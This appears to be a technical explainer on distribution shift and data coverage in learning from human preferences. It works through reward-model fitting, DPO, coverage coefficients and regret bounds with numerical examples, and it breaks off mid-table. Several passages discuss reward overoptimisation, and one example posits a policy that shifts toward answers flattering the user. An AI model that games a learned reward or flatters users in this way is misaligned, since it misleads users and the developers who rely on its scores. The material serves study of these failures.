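# Distribution shift and data coverage in learning from human preference data

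## Learning from comparisons and what it means for data to cover a policy

Developers train language models partly on preference data, which record a prompt, two candidate responses, and which one a person preferred. The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns these records into a scoring function and then trains the model to produce responses that score well. Comparisons are popular because people usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. But the trained model writes its own answers, which may be unlike any that people have compared. This gap between what people labelled and what the model now produces is a case of distribution shift. Coverage concerns whether the labelled data include enough of what the model produces.

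Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Asked who the South African president is, the model Flan-T5-XXL gave only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking recent sources, because political positions change. The person comparing the answers preferred GPT-4's.

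### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from such a record, RLHF assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, a number for how good it is. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links rewards to choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A gap of 1.39 gives the better one an 80% chance.

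Nobody observes $r^*$, so developers fit a reward model $\hat r$ in its place. Usually, as Liu and colleagues describe, they take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and add one that returns a single number. Maximum-likelihood fitting then looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. With $y^w$ for the preferred response and $y^l$ for the other, it minimises

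$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^w) - r(x_i,y_i^l)\big)$$

If the reward model at first scores the two South African answers equally, the loss on that record is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and each training step raises the Ramaphosa answer relative to the Zuma one. A single record cannot settle how far to raise it, since the likelihood keeps climbing as the gap widens. Disagreement between people settles it. Suppose that 100 people compare these two answers and 80 choose the second. The best-fitting gap is then $\log(80/20) \approx 1.39$. (The count is invented, and the rest of the example builds on it.)

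The loss depends on the reward only through differences between two responses to the same prompt. Add any function $f(x)$ of the prompt to the reward, and it cancels:

$$[r(x,y_1)+f(x)] - [r(x,y_2)+f(x)] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

So a reward model can fit the data perfectly and still give 7 to a poor answer about South Africa and 2 to an excellent answer about algebra, because the two scores have no common zero point.

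Even within one prompt, the comparisons have to link all the responses. If people compare answer A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D, the data determine the gap within each pair but not whether A beats C. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat this case as a graph, with a point for each response and a line for each compared pair. The comparisons can determine every gap only if the graph is connected.

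### From a reward to a policy

A policy, here the language model, gives a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training starts from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before preference training. In the standard setup, this model also generates both responses in every compared pair. PRISM's answers instead come from different models, so suppose from here on that one reference policy gives the Zuma answer 80% of the time and the Ramaphosa answer 20% of the time.

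Training then maximises the learned reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

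The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The formula multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. With $\beta = 0.5$ in the example, a reward gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds of the Ramaphosa answer by $e^{2.77} = 16$, from 1:4 to 4:1, raising its probability from 20% to 80%. Adding a term $f(x)$ to the reward would not change these probabilities, because $Z(x)$ cancels it. Rafailov and colleagues prove in general that rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

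With real text, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which would take too much computation. RLHF therefore approximates the solution by sampling responses from the current policy, scoring them with the reward model and adjusting the policy, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. It starts by solving the formula above for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The expensive term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels as soon as one puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Write $s_\pi(x,y)$ for the other term, $\beta$ times the log of the density ratio between the policy and the reference. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

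$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\pi(x,y^w) - s_\pi(x,y^l)\big)\big]$$

Minimising this loss is ordinary classification on the recorded pairs, and the model doesn't need to generate anything during training. For the policy that gives the Ramaphosa answer 80% of the time, the expression inside $\sigma$ equals $0.5\,(\log 4 + \log 4) = 1.39$. This makes $\sigma$ equal to 0.8, which matches the 80 votes in 100. DPO and RLHF reach the same policy in this example.

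How good that policy is depends on its true expected reward, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi}[r^*(x,y)]$. The regret of a learned policy $\hat\pi$ against a comparison policy $\pi^*$, usually the best one, is $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$. If the true gap in the example is also 1.39, the best policy always gives the Ramaphosa answer, and the trained policy has a regret of $0.2 \times 1.39 \approx 0.28$, all of it due to the penalty. In practice the fitted gap is also wrong, so part of the regret comes from noisy labels and part from distribution shift. The next section separates these two parts.

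### Shift in prompts and shift in responses

A prompt $x$ and response $y$ occur together with probability $\rho(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$, and either factor can change after labelling ends. Prompts shift when $\rho$ changes, for example, when labellers compared answers to trivia questions but users now ask about tenancy law. Responses shift when $\pi$ changes, so that the same question gets a new kind of answer.

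Prompt shift depends on who uses the system and for what, while response shift comes from training, which is meant to make the policy answer differently from the reference. In the example, the reward model learned from pairs of answers drawn at random from the reference policy. Both are Zuma answers in 64% of these pairs, and both are Ramaphosa answers in only 4%. After training, the proportions reverse. Ramaphosa answers still differ from one another (some give a wrong date, some bury the name under caveats), and comparisons among them now matter most, but the reward model has the fewest labels for those comparisons.

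The effect does not require a change in the task. According to *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), responses shift whenever training samples them from an evolving policy, even if the prompts and reward function stay fixed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the reward model typically matches the policy's distribution only at the first training step. After that, the reward model that best fits the old responses is generally no longer the best fit for the new ones, even with unlimited labels on the old responses.

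That last claim assumes misspecification, meaning that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the true reward $r^*$ everywhere. Similarly, when a straight line is fit to points on a curve, the best line depends on which stretch of the curve the points come from. A reward model flexible enough to match $r^*$ exactly would not have this problem given unlimited labels on every kind of response. With finite labels, it would still be least reliable where labels are sparse.

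Overoptimisation occurs when the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) attribute it to this drift. Their intuition is that the policy has moved into a region where the reward model is inaccurate.

Drift does not always end that way. In one experiment, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, against a judge model whose confidence the researchers had calibrated. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the trained model's true accuracy, even though its answers kept changing. The researchers could check this because the questions had an answer key. Human preferences have none, so developers have to look for indirect signs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking, among other things, responses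 with an unusually high reward but weak independent validation.

### Measuring coverage

The usual measures of coverage come from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy from a fixed dataset and cannot try new actions. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, motivate this setting with medicine and online education, where experimenting on real patients or students can do harm. RLHF on a fixed set of comparisons has the same structure, and its reference policy corresponds to past practice in the medical example. RLHF is simpler in that theorists can treat a whole response as a single action, but harder because the data contain choices and no rewards.

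The basic quantity is the density ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is how many times more often the policy gives a response than the data do. Huang and colleagues average it over the policy's own responses to get the coverage coefficient:

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

For the trained policy in the example, the ratio is $0.8/0.2 = 4$ on the Ramaphosa answer and $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ on the Zuma answer. The policy gives the first 80% of the time and the second 20%, so

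$$C^\pi = 0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 3.25$$

A policy identical to the reference has a coefficient of 1, the lowest possible value. The excess over 1, here 2.25, is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, $\sum_y (\pi-\pi_{\text{ref}})^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. (Huang and colleagues define the divergence with a factor of one half, so they write the identity as $C^\pi = 1 + 2D_{\chi^2}$.) In their guarantees, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the coefficient. If the learned policy gives some response that the reference policy never gives, the coefficient is infinite. Statisticians use the term "overlap" for the condition that rules this out, which the section on confounders also covers.

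*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) uses the largest density ratio instead of the average. In the example, the largest ratio would be 4. This measure is stricter because one badly covered response is enough to raise it.

Either number describes one policy, and it matters a lot which policy must have a small one. If the reference in the example instead gives the Ramaphosa answer only 1% of the time, the policy that always answers Zuma has a coefficient of about 1.01, and the policy that always answers Ramaphosa has a coefficient of 100. Single-policy coverage requires only that the data cover the policy one wants to match, while all-policy coverage requires that they cover every policy the learner might choose. Under all-policy coverage, the relevant number here is therefore 100, whichever answer is better.

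Coverage of policies that nobody wants matters because the learner might pick one of them by mistake. Among 1,000 pairs from the altered reference policy, only about 20 would contain one answer of each kind. If the rare answer looks good in those 20 by chance, a learner that simply maximises the fitted reward will switch to it. Jiang and Xie show that the standard guarantee for such learners requires the data to cover both the best policy and the learned one. Nobody knows in advance which policy will be learned, so the safe assumption is that the data must cover every policy the learner could choose. Single-policy coverage can be enough for learners that choose using a cautious estimate, which is lower where data are thin. This approach is called pessimism, and a later section works through an example.

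Chi and colleagues therefore list distribution shift and limited coverage as separate problems. If the Zuma answer really were better, the altered example would have almost no shift between the data and the best policy, but the data would still cover the alternative very poorly.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define a condition between these two, called local coverage, which requires the data to cover only policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. They prove that DPO is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only under the all-policy condition, whereas local coverage is enough for methods that sample from the policy during training and directly penalise its divergence from the reference. The agreement between DPO and RLHF in the two-answer example therefore does not hold for every dataset.

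### Covering features instead of exact texts

Taken literally, all-policy coverage is unachievable in practice for language. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about $10^{94}$ different responses of 20 tokens. Under any data distribution, at least one of them has probability at most $10^{-94}$, so the policy that always gives that response has a coefficient of at least $10^{94}$. Jiang and Xie make the same point with a branching tree of decisions.

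Reward models can do better than this because they do not learn about each text separately. Suppose the reward is linear, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where the features $\phi(x,y)$ are the numbers that the network computes for a prompt and response just before its final layer (4,096 of them in the model LLaMA 7B). Fitting the reward is then logistic regression on the difference between the features of the two compared responses. Zhu and colleagues collect these differences in a matrix:

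$$\Sigma_D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\phi(x_i,y_i^1)-\phi(x_i,y_i^0)\big)\big(\phi(x_i,y_i^1)-\phi(x_i,y_i^0)\big)^\top$$

For any direction $u$ of unit length in feature space, $u^\top\Sigma_D u$ is the average squared difference between compared responses along that direction. Where it is large, the comparisons pin the reward down well. Where it is zero, no comparison bears on the reward at all. Their measure of how well the data cover a policy is

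$$\Big\|(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}[\phi(x,\pi(x))]-v\big)\Big\|_2$$

in which $\lambda$ is a small number that makes the inverse exist, and $\pi(x)$ is the response of a policy that always gives the same one to a prompt. The expression measures how far the policy's average features lie from a reference point $v$, and it counts distance along poorly compared directions as longer. The reference point is there because only differences matter. If every answer is in English, the comparisons contain nothing about the value of writing in English, and subtracting a typical answer removes that irrelevant feature from the sum.

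Two features are enough to show the benefit of this in the South African example. Let the first be 1 if the answer names the right president and the second be 1 if it advises checking recent sources. The Zuma answer is then $(0,0)$ and the Ramaphosa answer $(1,1)$. Suppose a new answer names Ramaphosa and gives the same advice in words nobody has labelled. Its density ratio is infinite, but its features are still $(1,1)$, so the data cover it. Jiang and Xie note that in offline reinforcement learning generally, data can cover feature directions well even when the raw density ratio is infinite.

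The same two features also show a gap in the data that the density ratio for the original pair does not reveal. Every informative comparison has the difference $(1,1)$, so the labels determine only the sum $\theta_1+\theta_2 = 1.39$. People may have rewarded the correct name, the advice, or both. An answer that names Zuma and advises checking recent sources has the reward $\theta_2$, which could be 0, 1.39, or some other value. No number of additional labels on the original pair would narrow it down, but one comparison between two answers that differ only in the advice would begin to do so.

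How much this helps in practice depends on the features. Zhu and colleagues hold $\phi$ fixed in their analysis but note that developers may continue training it along with the reward. That training changes which responses count as similar, so a matrix computed at the start may not describe the reward model that the policy is later trained against.

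## A bound that separates estimation error from distribution shift

Regret compares two policies by a reward that nobody observes, but it can be rewritten in terms of the reward model, as two reward-model errors and a shortfall in training. Each reward-model error is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the reward model's typical error on the kind of responses that people labelled, which more labels usually reduce. The second is the square root of the coverage coefficient, which grows as the policy moves away from those responses.

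### Three parts of regret

Write $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for the average over prompts from $\rho$ and responses from $\pi$. Adding and subtracting the learned reward of both policies gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*-\hat r]}_{\text{error on the best policy}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]}_{\text{gap in learned reward}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r^*]}_{\text{error on the learned policy}}$$

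This holds for any reward model and any two policies. The error on the best policy is positive when the reward model scores that policy's responses too low, and the error on the learned policy is positive when the model scores the learned policy's responses too high. Adding a function $f(x)$ of the prompt to $\hat r$ lowers one error by as much as it raises the other, so the arbitrary zero point of the reward has no effect on regret.

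Training controls the gap in learned reward. If $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat r$ exactly, the gap is zero or negative, because no policy has a higher learned reward. With a KL penalty the gap can be positive, but it is at most $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, because $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ on the penalised objective. In the South African example the reward model was exact, so the whole regret of 0.28 was a gap in learned reward, within the bound of $0.5\times\log 5\approx 0.80$.

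The reward model's error on the learned policy is much harder to control than its error on the best policy. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves a version of the identity for multi-step decisions and explains why. The best policy does not depend on the dataset, so if the reward estimates are unbiased, their errors on its responses average to zero over possible datasets. The learned policy depends on the dataset because training picked it for its high scores, and a score can be high because the response is good or because noise pushed it up.

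An example with two responses shows this. Like the illustration by Jin and colleagues, it uses numerical scores instead of comparisons. Suppose people score response A, whose true reward is 0.5, a hundred times, and response B, whose true reward is 0, only once. Each score has noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the average for A has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the single score for B has one of 1. Neither estimate is biased, but B's estimate is higher in about 31% of datasets, and a learner that picks the higher estimate then gets 0.5 less reward than A would give. Averaged over those datasets, the error on the best policy is 0.01, the gap in learned reward is −0.64, and the error on the learned policy, which is the overestimate of B, is 1.13. These add up to the regret of 0.50.

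The negative gap means that the learner beats the best policy when both are judged by the learner's own scores. Overoptimisation, which a later section discusses in summarisation and chat models, looks the same.

The identity also explains why pessimism needs only single-policy coverage. Suppose the learner subtracts from each reward estimate a margin large enough to cover its probable error. The reduced estimate then almost never exceeds the true reward, so the error on the learned policy is zero or negative. Jin and colleagues show that the regret is then at most twice the average margin on the best policy's responses, so having little data on other responses does not loosen the bound.

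### What makes a measured score wrong

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds a related quantity, the generalisation error, which is the distance between a policy's measured score and its true score. The true score is the policy's expected true reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy. To measure the score, developers sample $K$ responses from the policy to each of $n$ prompts, then average the learned reward minus an estimate of the KL penalty. The estimate uses each response's log density ratio, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Rare responses can have extreme log ratios, so developers often clip these log ratios to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$.

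The measured score can be wrong because the sample is finite, because clipping changes the penalty, or because the reward model is wrong about the policy's responses. Tang and colleagues call these sampling error, KL-clipping error and reward-shift error, and the generalisation error is at most their sum.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the sampling error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

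$$(1+2\beta\tau)\,\alpha,\qquad \alpha=\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 prompts, four responses to each, $\beta=0.1$, $\tau=5$ and 95% confidence, this comes to 0.14. Unlimited responses to the same prompts would still leave 0.09. If developers use the same sample to choose among 20 saved versions of the policy, allowing for that choice raises the figure to 0.19. The calculation uses no human labels because the reward model scores the responses. Sampling error is therefore separate from the reward model's estimation error.

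The KL-clipping error is at most $\beta$ times the average amount that clipping removes from the log ratios. A larger sample does not reduce this error. A higher threshold does, but it increases the sampling error. Under the bound, clipping a fraction $2\alpha$ of responses balances the two errors best. That fraction is about 14% in this example and shrinks as the sample grows.

### From labelled responses to the policy's responses

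The reward-shift error compares the learned policy's value under the learned reward with its value under the true reward. Both values include the same exact penalty, so the penalty cancels and leaves $|\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r^*]|$. This is the absolute value of the error on the learned policy in the regret identity.

To bound it, let $D_{\text{train}}$ be the distribution of labelled data, with prompts from $\rho_{\text{label}}$ and responses from the reference policy. Let $D_\pi$ be the distribution that the policy meets and produces, with prompts from $\rho$ and responses from $\pi$. Write $e=\hat r-r^*$ for the reward model's error and $w=D_\pi/D_{\text{train}}$ for the density ratio. An average under one distribution is then a weighted average under the other:

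$$\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[e]=\sum_{x,y}D_{\text{train}}(x,y)\,w(x,y)\,e(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[w\,e]$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the product of the two root mean squares:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[e]\big|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[e^2]}=\sqrt{C^\pi}\;\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$$

The last step uses $\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[w^2]=\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[w]$, which is the coverage coefficient, now with prompts included. The other factor, $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$, is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the training distribution. (Tang and colleagues give the name "coverage coefficient" to the square root, $\sqrt{C^\pi}$.)

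The inequality holds for every policy at once, including one that training selected by maximising $\hat r$, so it accounts for the selection effect in the example of A and B. Applying it to the policy that training produced requires that policy's coefficient.

### A response type that rises from 1% to 50%

Suppose that 1% of the labelled responses are of some type T, for example answers that open by praising the user, and that the learned policy gives such answers 50% of the time. The density ratio is $0.5/0.01=50$ on type T and $0.5/0.99\approx0.505$ on everything else, so

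$$C^\pi=0.5\times50+0.5\times0.505\approx25.3,\qquad\sqrt{C^\pi}\approx5.03$$

A root-mean-square training error of 0.05 can therefore become an average error of 0.25 on the policy's responses. This happens when nearly all of the error is on type T. For example, a reward model that scores type T 0.5 too high and all other responses correctly has a training error of $\sqrt{0.01\times0.25}=0.05$ and an average error under the policy of $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. If the reward model instead scores every response 0.05 too high, the training error is the same, but the average error under the policy is only 0.05.

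Statistical error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so four times as many labels would halve the training error to 0.025 and the bound to 0.13. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of type T in the data, with the policy's share fixed at 50%.

| Share of type T in the data | Coverage coefficient | Bound at a training error of 0.05 | Bound after four times the labels |
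|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 25.3 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.1% | 250.3 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0% | infinite | none | none |

Raising the share of type T from 1% to 10% lowers the bound more than quadrupling the labels does, provided that the training error on the new mixture is again 0.05. If the share is zero, the density ratio is undefined and the derivation fails at its first step. Even with four times the labels, the reward model could then have no training error and still be wrong by 1 on every response of type T, for an average error of 0.5 under the policy.

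### Prompt shift and response shift multiply

The density ratio is itself a product, $w=\frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, and Tang and colleagues use this to separate the two sources of shift. Written as sums, their result is

$$C^\pi\le\sum_x\frac{\rho(x)^2}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}\;\times\;\max_x\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

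The left factor depends only on prompts. The right factor is the policy's coverage coefficient on its worst-covered prompt.

Suppose 5% of the labelled prompts are about tenancy law, but 40% of users' prompts are about it, and the mix of prompts within each group stays the same. The prompt factor is $0.4^2/0.05+0.6^2/0.95\approx3.6$. If the policy has a coefficient of 3.25 on every prompt, as the trained policy did in the South African example, the product is 11.6. Training error can then grow by a factor of 3.4, compared with 1.8 from the change in responses alone.

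Taking the worst prompt can overstate the problem. If the policy has changed its answers only on prompts other than tenancy questions, the exact coefficient is 4.4, but the product is still 11.6. If it has changed only its tenancy answers, the exact coefficient is 10.8. The two factors also need different remedies. Labelling more tenancy questions reduces the prompt factor, but reducing the policy factor requires labelling responses more like the policy's own or keeping the policy closer to the reference.

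### From a wrong score to regret

A bound on generalisation error does not by itself bound regret. A reward model that scores every answer 0.3 too high has a large generalisation error but causes no regret, because the ranking of policies stays the same. Conversely, developers could measure a poor policy's score perfectly, and the policy would still have high regret.

The regret identity supplies the missing step. It contains one reward-model error for each policy, and the change of measure applies to both:

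$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\Big(\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}+\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}\Big)\,\varepsilon_{\text{train}}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose the best policy never gives a response of type T. That policy's coefficient is $1/0.99\approx1.01$, so with $\beta=0.1$ the bound on regret is $0.05+0.25=0.30$, plus a negligible penalty term. Most of the bound comes from the learned policy's poor coverage.

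The actual regret in this case is far smaller if rewards are constant within type T and within the rest, and training finds the exact solution of the penalised objective. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy chooses type T half the time only if the reward model scores it higher than the rest by $0.1\times\log 99\approx0.46$. A training error of 0.05 allows that difference to be wrong by at most 0.50, so type T is at worst 0.04 worse than the rest, and choosing it half the time lowers expected reward by at most 0.02. The policy can therefore be nearly optimal even when its measured score is wrong by 0.25. But if the penalty is negligible, the policy switches entirely to type T as soon as its score is slightly higher. Regret can then reach 0.50, close to the bound of 0.55 for that policy.

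*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) captures some of this protection by counting the penalty as part of the objective and comparing the learned policy with the best one under that objective. In the notation used here, the bound is $\frac{1}{2\beta}$ times a density ratio times the variance of the reward model's error on the labelled distribution. The variance is a squared quantity, so four times as many labels can divide this bound by four rather than by two. The density ratio is the largest one, not the average, and must cover every policy on a path between the learned policy and the best one. The bound also grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

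### When more labels help

In all of these bounds, labels affect the bound only through the training error, so whether it is worth collecting more labels depends on why the reward model is wrong.

When support is thin, meaning that the relevant responses appear in the data but only rarely, more labels help slowly. The guarantee that Huang and colleagues prove for their pessimistic method requires about 25 times as many comparisons for a comparison policy with a coefficient of 25.3 as for one identical to the reference. The choice of learner also matters, since maximum likelihood can fail at every sample size, as the next section proves for a small decision problem.

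Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a case where thin support is especially harmful. A model has one good output and $K$ bad ones, and the bad ones have total probability $\epsilon$. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for each bad one, but an automated judge scores each bad output $\gamma$ higher than the good one. Experts label outputs sampled from the model, and each label corrects the judge on that output only. With $\gamma=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the judge's average error on the model's outputs is only 0.02.

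With $K=100$, their theorem implies that even after about 7,100 labels, enough bad outputs remain uncorrected to dominate training. If the judge's margin is ten times the weight of the KL penalty, then with 95% probability the trained model produces bad outputs at least 96% of the time. The researchers propose sampling outputs for labelling from a distribution that gives more weight to outputs a trained model might plausibly come to favour. About 1,540 labels from that distribution are enough to correct every bad output with 95% probability. The assumption that a label corrects only its own output makes ordinary sampling look worse than it would for a reward model that generalises.

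A combination of features can also be rare in the data even when each feature is common. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers a reward that depends on two qualities, such as truthfulness and instruction-following. Learning how people trade them off requires pairs in which one response is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. For normally distributed qualities with correlation $c$, the share of such pairs is $\frac12-\frac{\arcsin c}{\pi}$. This share is 50% when the qualities are uncorrelated, 14% at a correlation of 0.9, and 4.5% at 0.99.

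How much accuracy is enough depends on the decision. For rankings, *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) notes that estimation error reverses the order of two responses only if it exceeds the margin between their rewards. A thinly covered response that is far worse than the alternatives may therefore need few labels.

**Missing support.** When the correlation is exactly 1, no pair separates the two qualities, and more comparisons from the same source will not change that. More data from the same source also cannot help when type T has a share of zero, or with the two disconnected pairs of answers in the previous section. Resolving these cases requires a new kind of comparison or an assumption about how rewards carry over from one response to another. In practice, the boundary between missing and thin support depends on the size of the dataset. A language model gives almost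 every text some positive probability, but a response with a probability of one in a million will probably not appear among 10,000 comparisons.

Developers can also fill a gap in the data with guessed labels. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) do this for driving and robot control in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*. They assume that when a person corrects the system, the same correction would also be right in the next few predicted situations. Their bound has separate terms for distribution shift and label quality. Extending the assumption further ahead covers more of the risky situations but makes the guessed labels less reliable.

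More labels can also make an estimate converge to the wrong value when the model is wrong or the data omit a cause of the preferences. Suppose experts prefer a terse answer to a detailed one 80% of the time, beginners prefer it 20% of the time, and the data do not record who made each choice. If three quarters of the labels come from experts, 65% of the choices favour the terse answer, and its fitted reward advantage approaches $\log(65/35)\approx0.62$. If three quarters come from beginners, it approaches −0.62. Each estimate becomes more precise as labels accumulate, but the mix of labellers determines which answer gets the higher estimated reward.

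A misspecified reward model behaves similarly. Its training error in the bound stops falling at some level above zero. If that level is 0.03 in the example of type T, the bound never falls below 0.15.

Reweighting can sometimes correct the limit. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) studies models trained on one distribution of inputs and used on another. It shows that when the model class is wrong, ordinary maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong fit for the new inputs, while maximum likelihood with each record weighted by its density ratio converges to the best available fit. The guarantee for the weighted version requires a bounded density ratio, so it does not extend to missing support. Weights based on prompts and responses also would not correct for a labeller's unrecorded expertise.

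### How far the bound can be trusted

The bound gives the largest error compatible with two numbers, and actual errors can be much smaller or can cancel. In the worst case, no method could do much better than the bound. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study algorithms that use an imperfect reward model to choose among a model's responses. For any such algorithm and any achievable coefficient $C$ of at least 16, they construct a case in which regret is at least $\frac14\sqrt{C}$ times the reward model's root-mean-square error, or 0.06 for a coefficient of 25.3 and an error of 0.05. They add that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality, so bounds based on it may be conservative.

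Developers also cannot compute the training error from their data. Tang and colleagues point out that it depends on the true reward, while the labels show only which response won. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor substitute because it depends only on which answer scores higher. In the South African example, a perfect reward model predicts 80% of the choices, and so does one that puts the reward gap at 0.1 or at 5. The log loss does distinguish these gaps, but converting it into a reward error requires knowing how much of the loss comes from people's disagreement.

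A reward model can be right even when the coverage coefficient is large or infinite, because it may extrapolate correctly if the model class contains the truth. Ge and colleagues prove that, in this case, maximum likelihood needs no limit on the density ratio. Their bound replaces the coverage coefficient with a comparison between how much information the old inputs carry about each parameter and how much predictions on the new inputs depend on it.

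One of their examples is logistic regression, the same kind of model as a linear reward model under Bradley-Terry. The training inputs lie on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and the new inputs lie on that sphere shifted by a distance $r$ in a direction that does not affect the outcome. The two spheres barely intersect, so the density ratio is unbounded. The excess log loss on the new inputs is still at most proportional to $(d+r^2)/n$, up to a logarithmic factor. With 100 dimensions and a shift of 10, this bound is only twice its value without a shift. The extrapolation works because the training inputs vary in every direction and so determine every parameter. The guarantee requires a sample size of order $d^4(1+r^6)$, about $10^{14}$ here, although the researchers acknowledge that this threshold may be much higher than necessary.

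## A small decision problem where maximum likelihood fails at every sample size

Extrapolation beyond the labelled responses works when the comparisons vary in every direction that matters. Zhu and colleagues constructed a small problem in which all but one of the comparisons vary in the same direction, however many are collected. Maximum likelihood then picks a bad response in more than a quarter of datasets, whatever their size.

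### Four responses and one deciding label

The problem has one prompt, four possible responses and a linear reward. Zhu and colleagues give only numbers, so suppose for illustration that the first feature is 1 if an answer contains an invented citation, and the second is 1 if it ends with a summary. The true parameters are $\theta^*=(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$, so an invented citation costs 1 and a summary adds 0.1. (The third feature is 0 for every response. Its parameter is there only because the setup requires the parameters to sum to zero.)

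Of the $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between $a_1$ and $a_2$, which both contain an invented citation. The remaining one is between $a_2$ and $a_3$. Nobody compares $a_4$, the best response, with anything. The last two columns of the table show the maximum likelihood estimates in a large dataset for each outcome of the comparison between $a_2$ and $a_3$.

| Response | Invented citation | Summary | True reward | Estimate if $a_2$ beats $a_3$ | Estimate if $a_3$ beats $a_2$ |
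|---|---|---|---|---|---|
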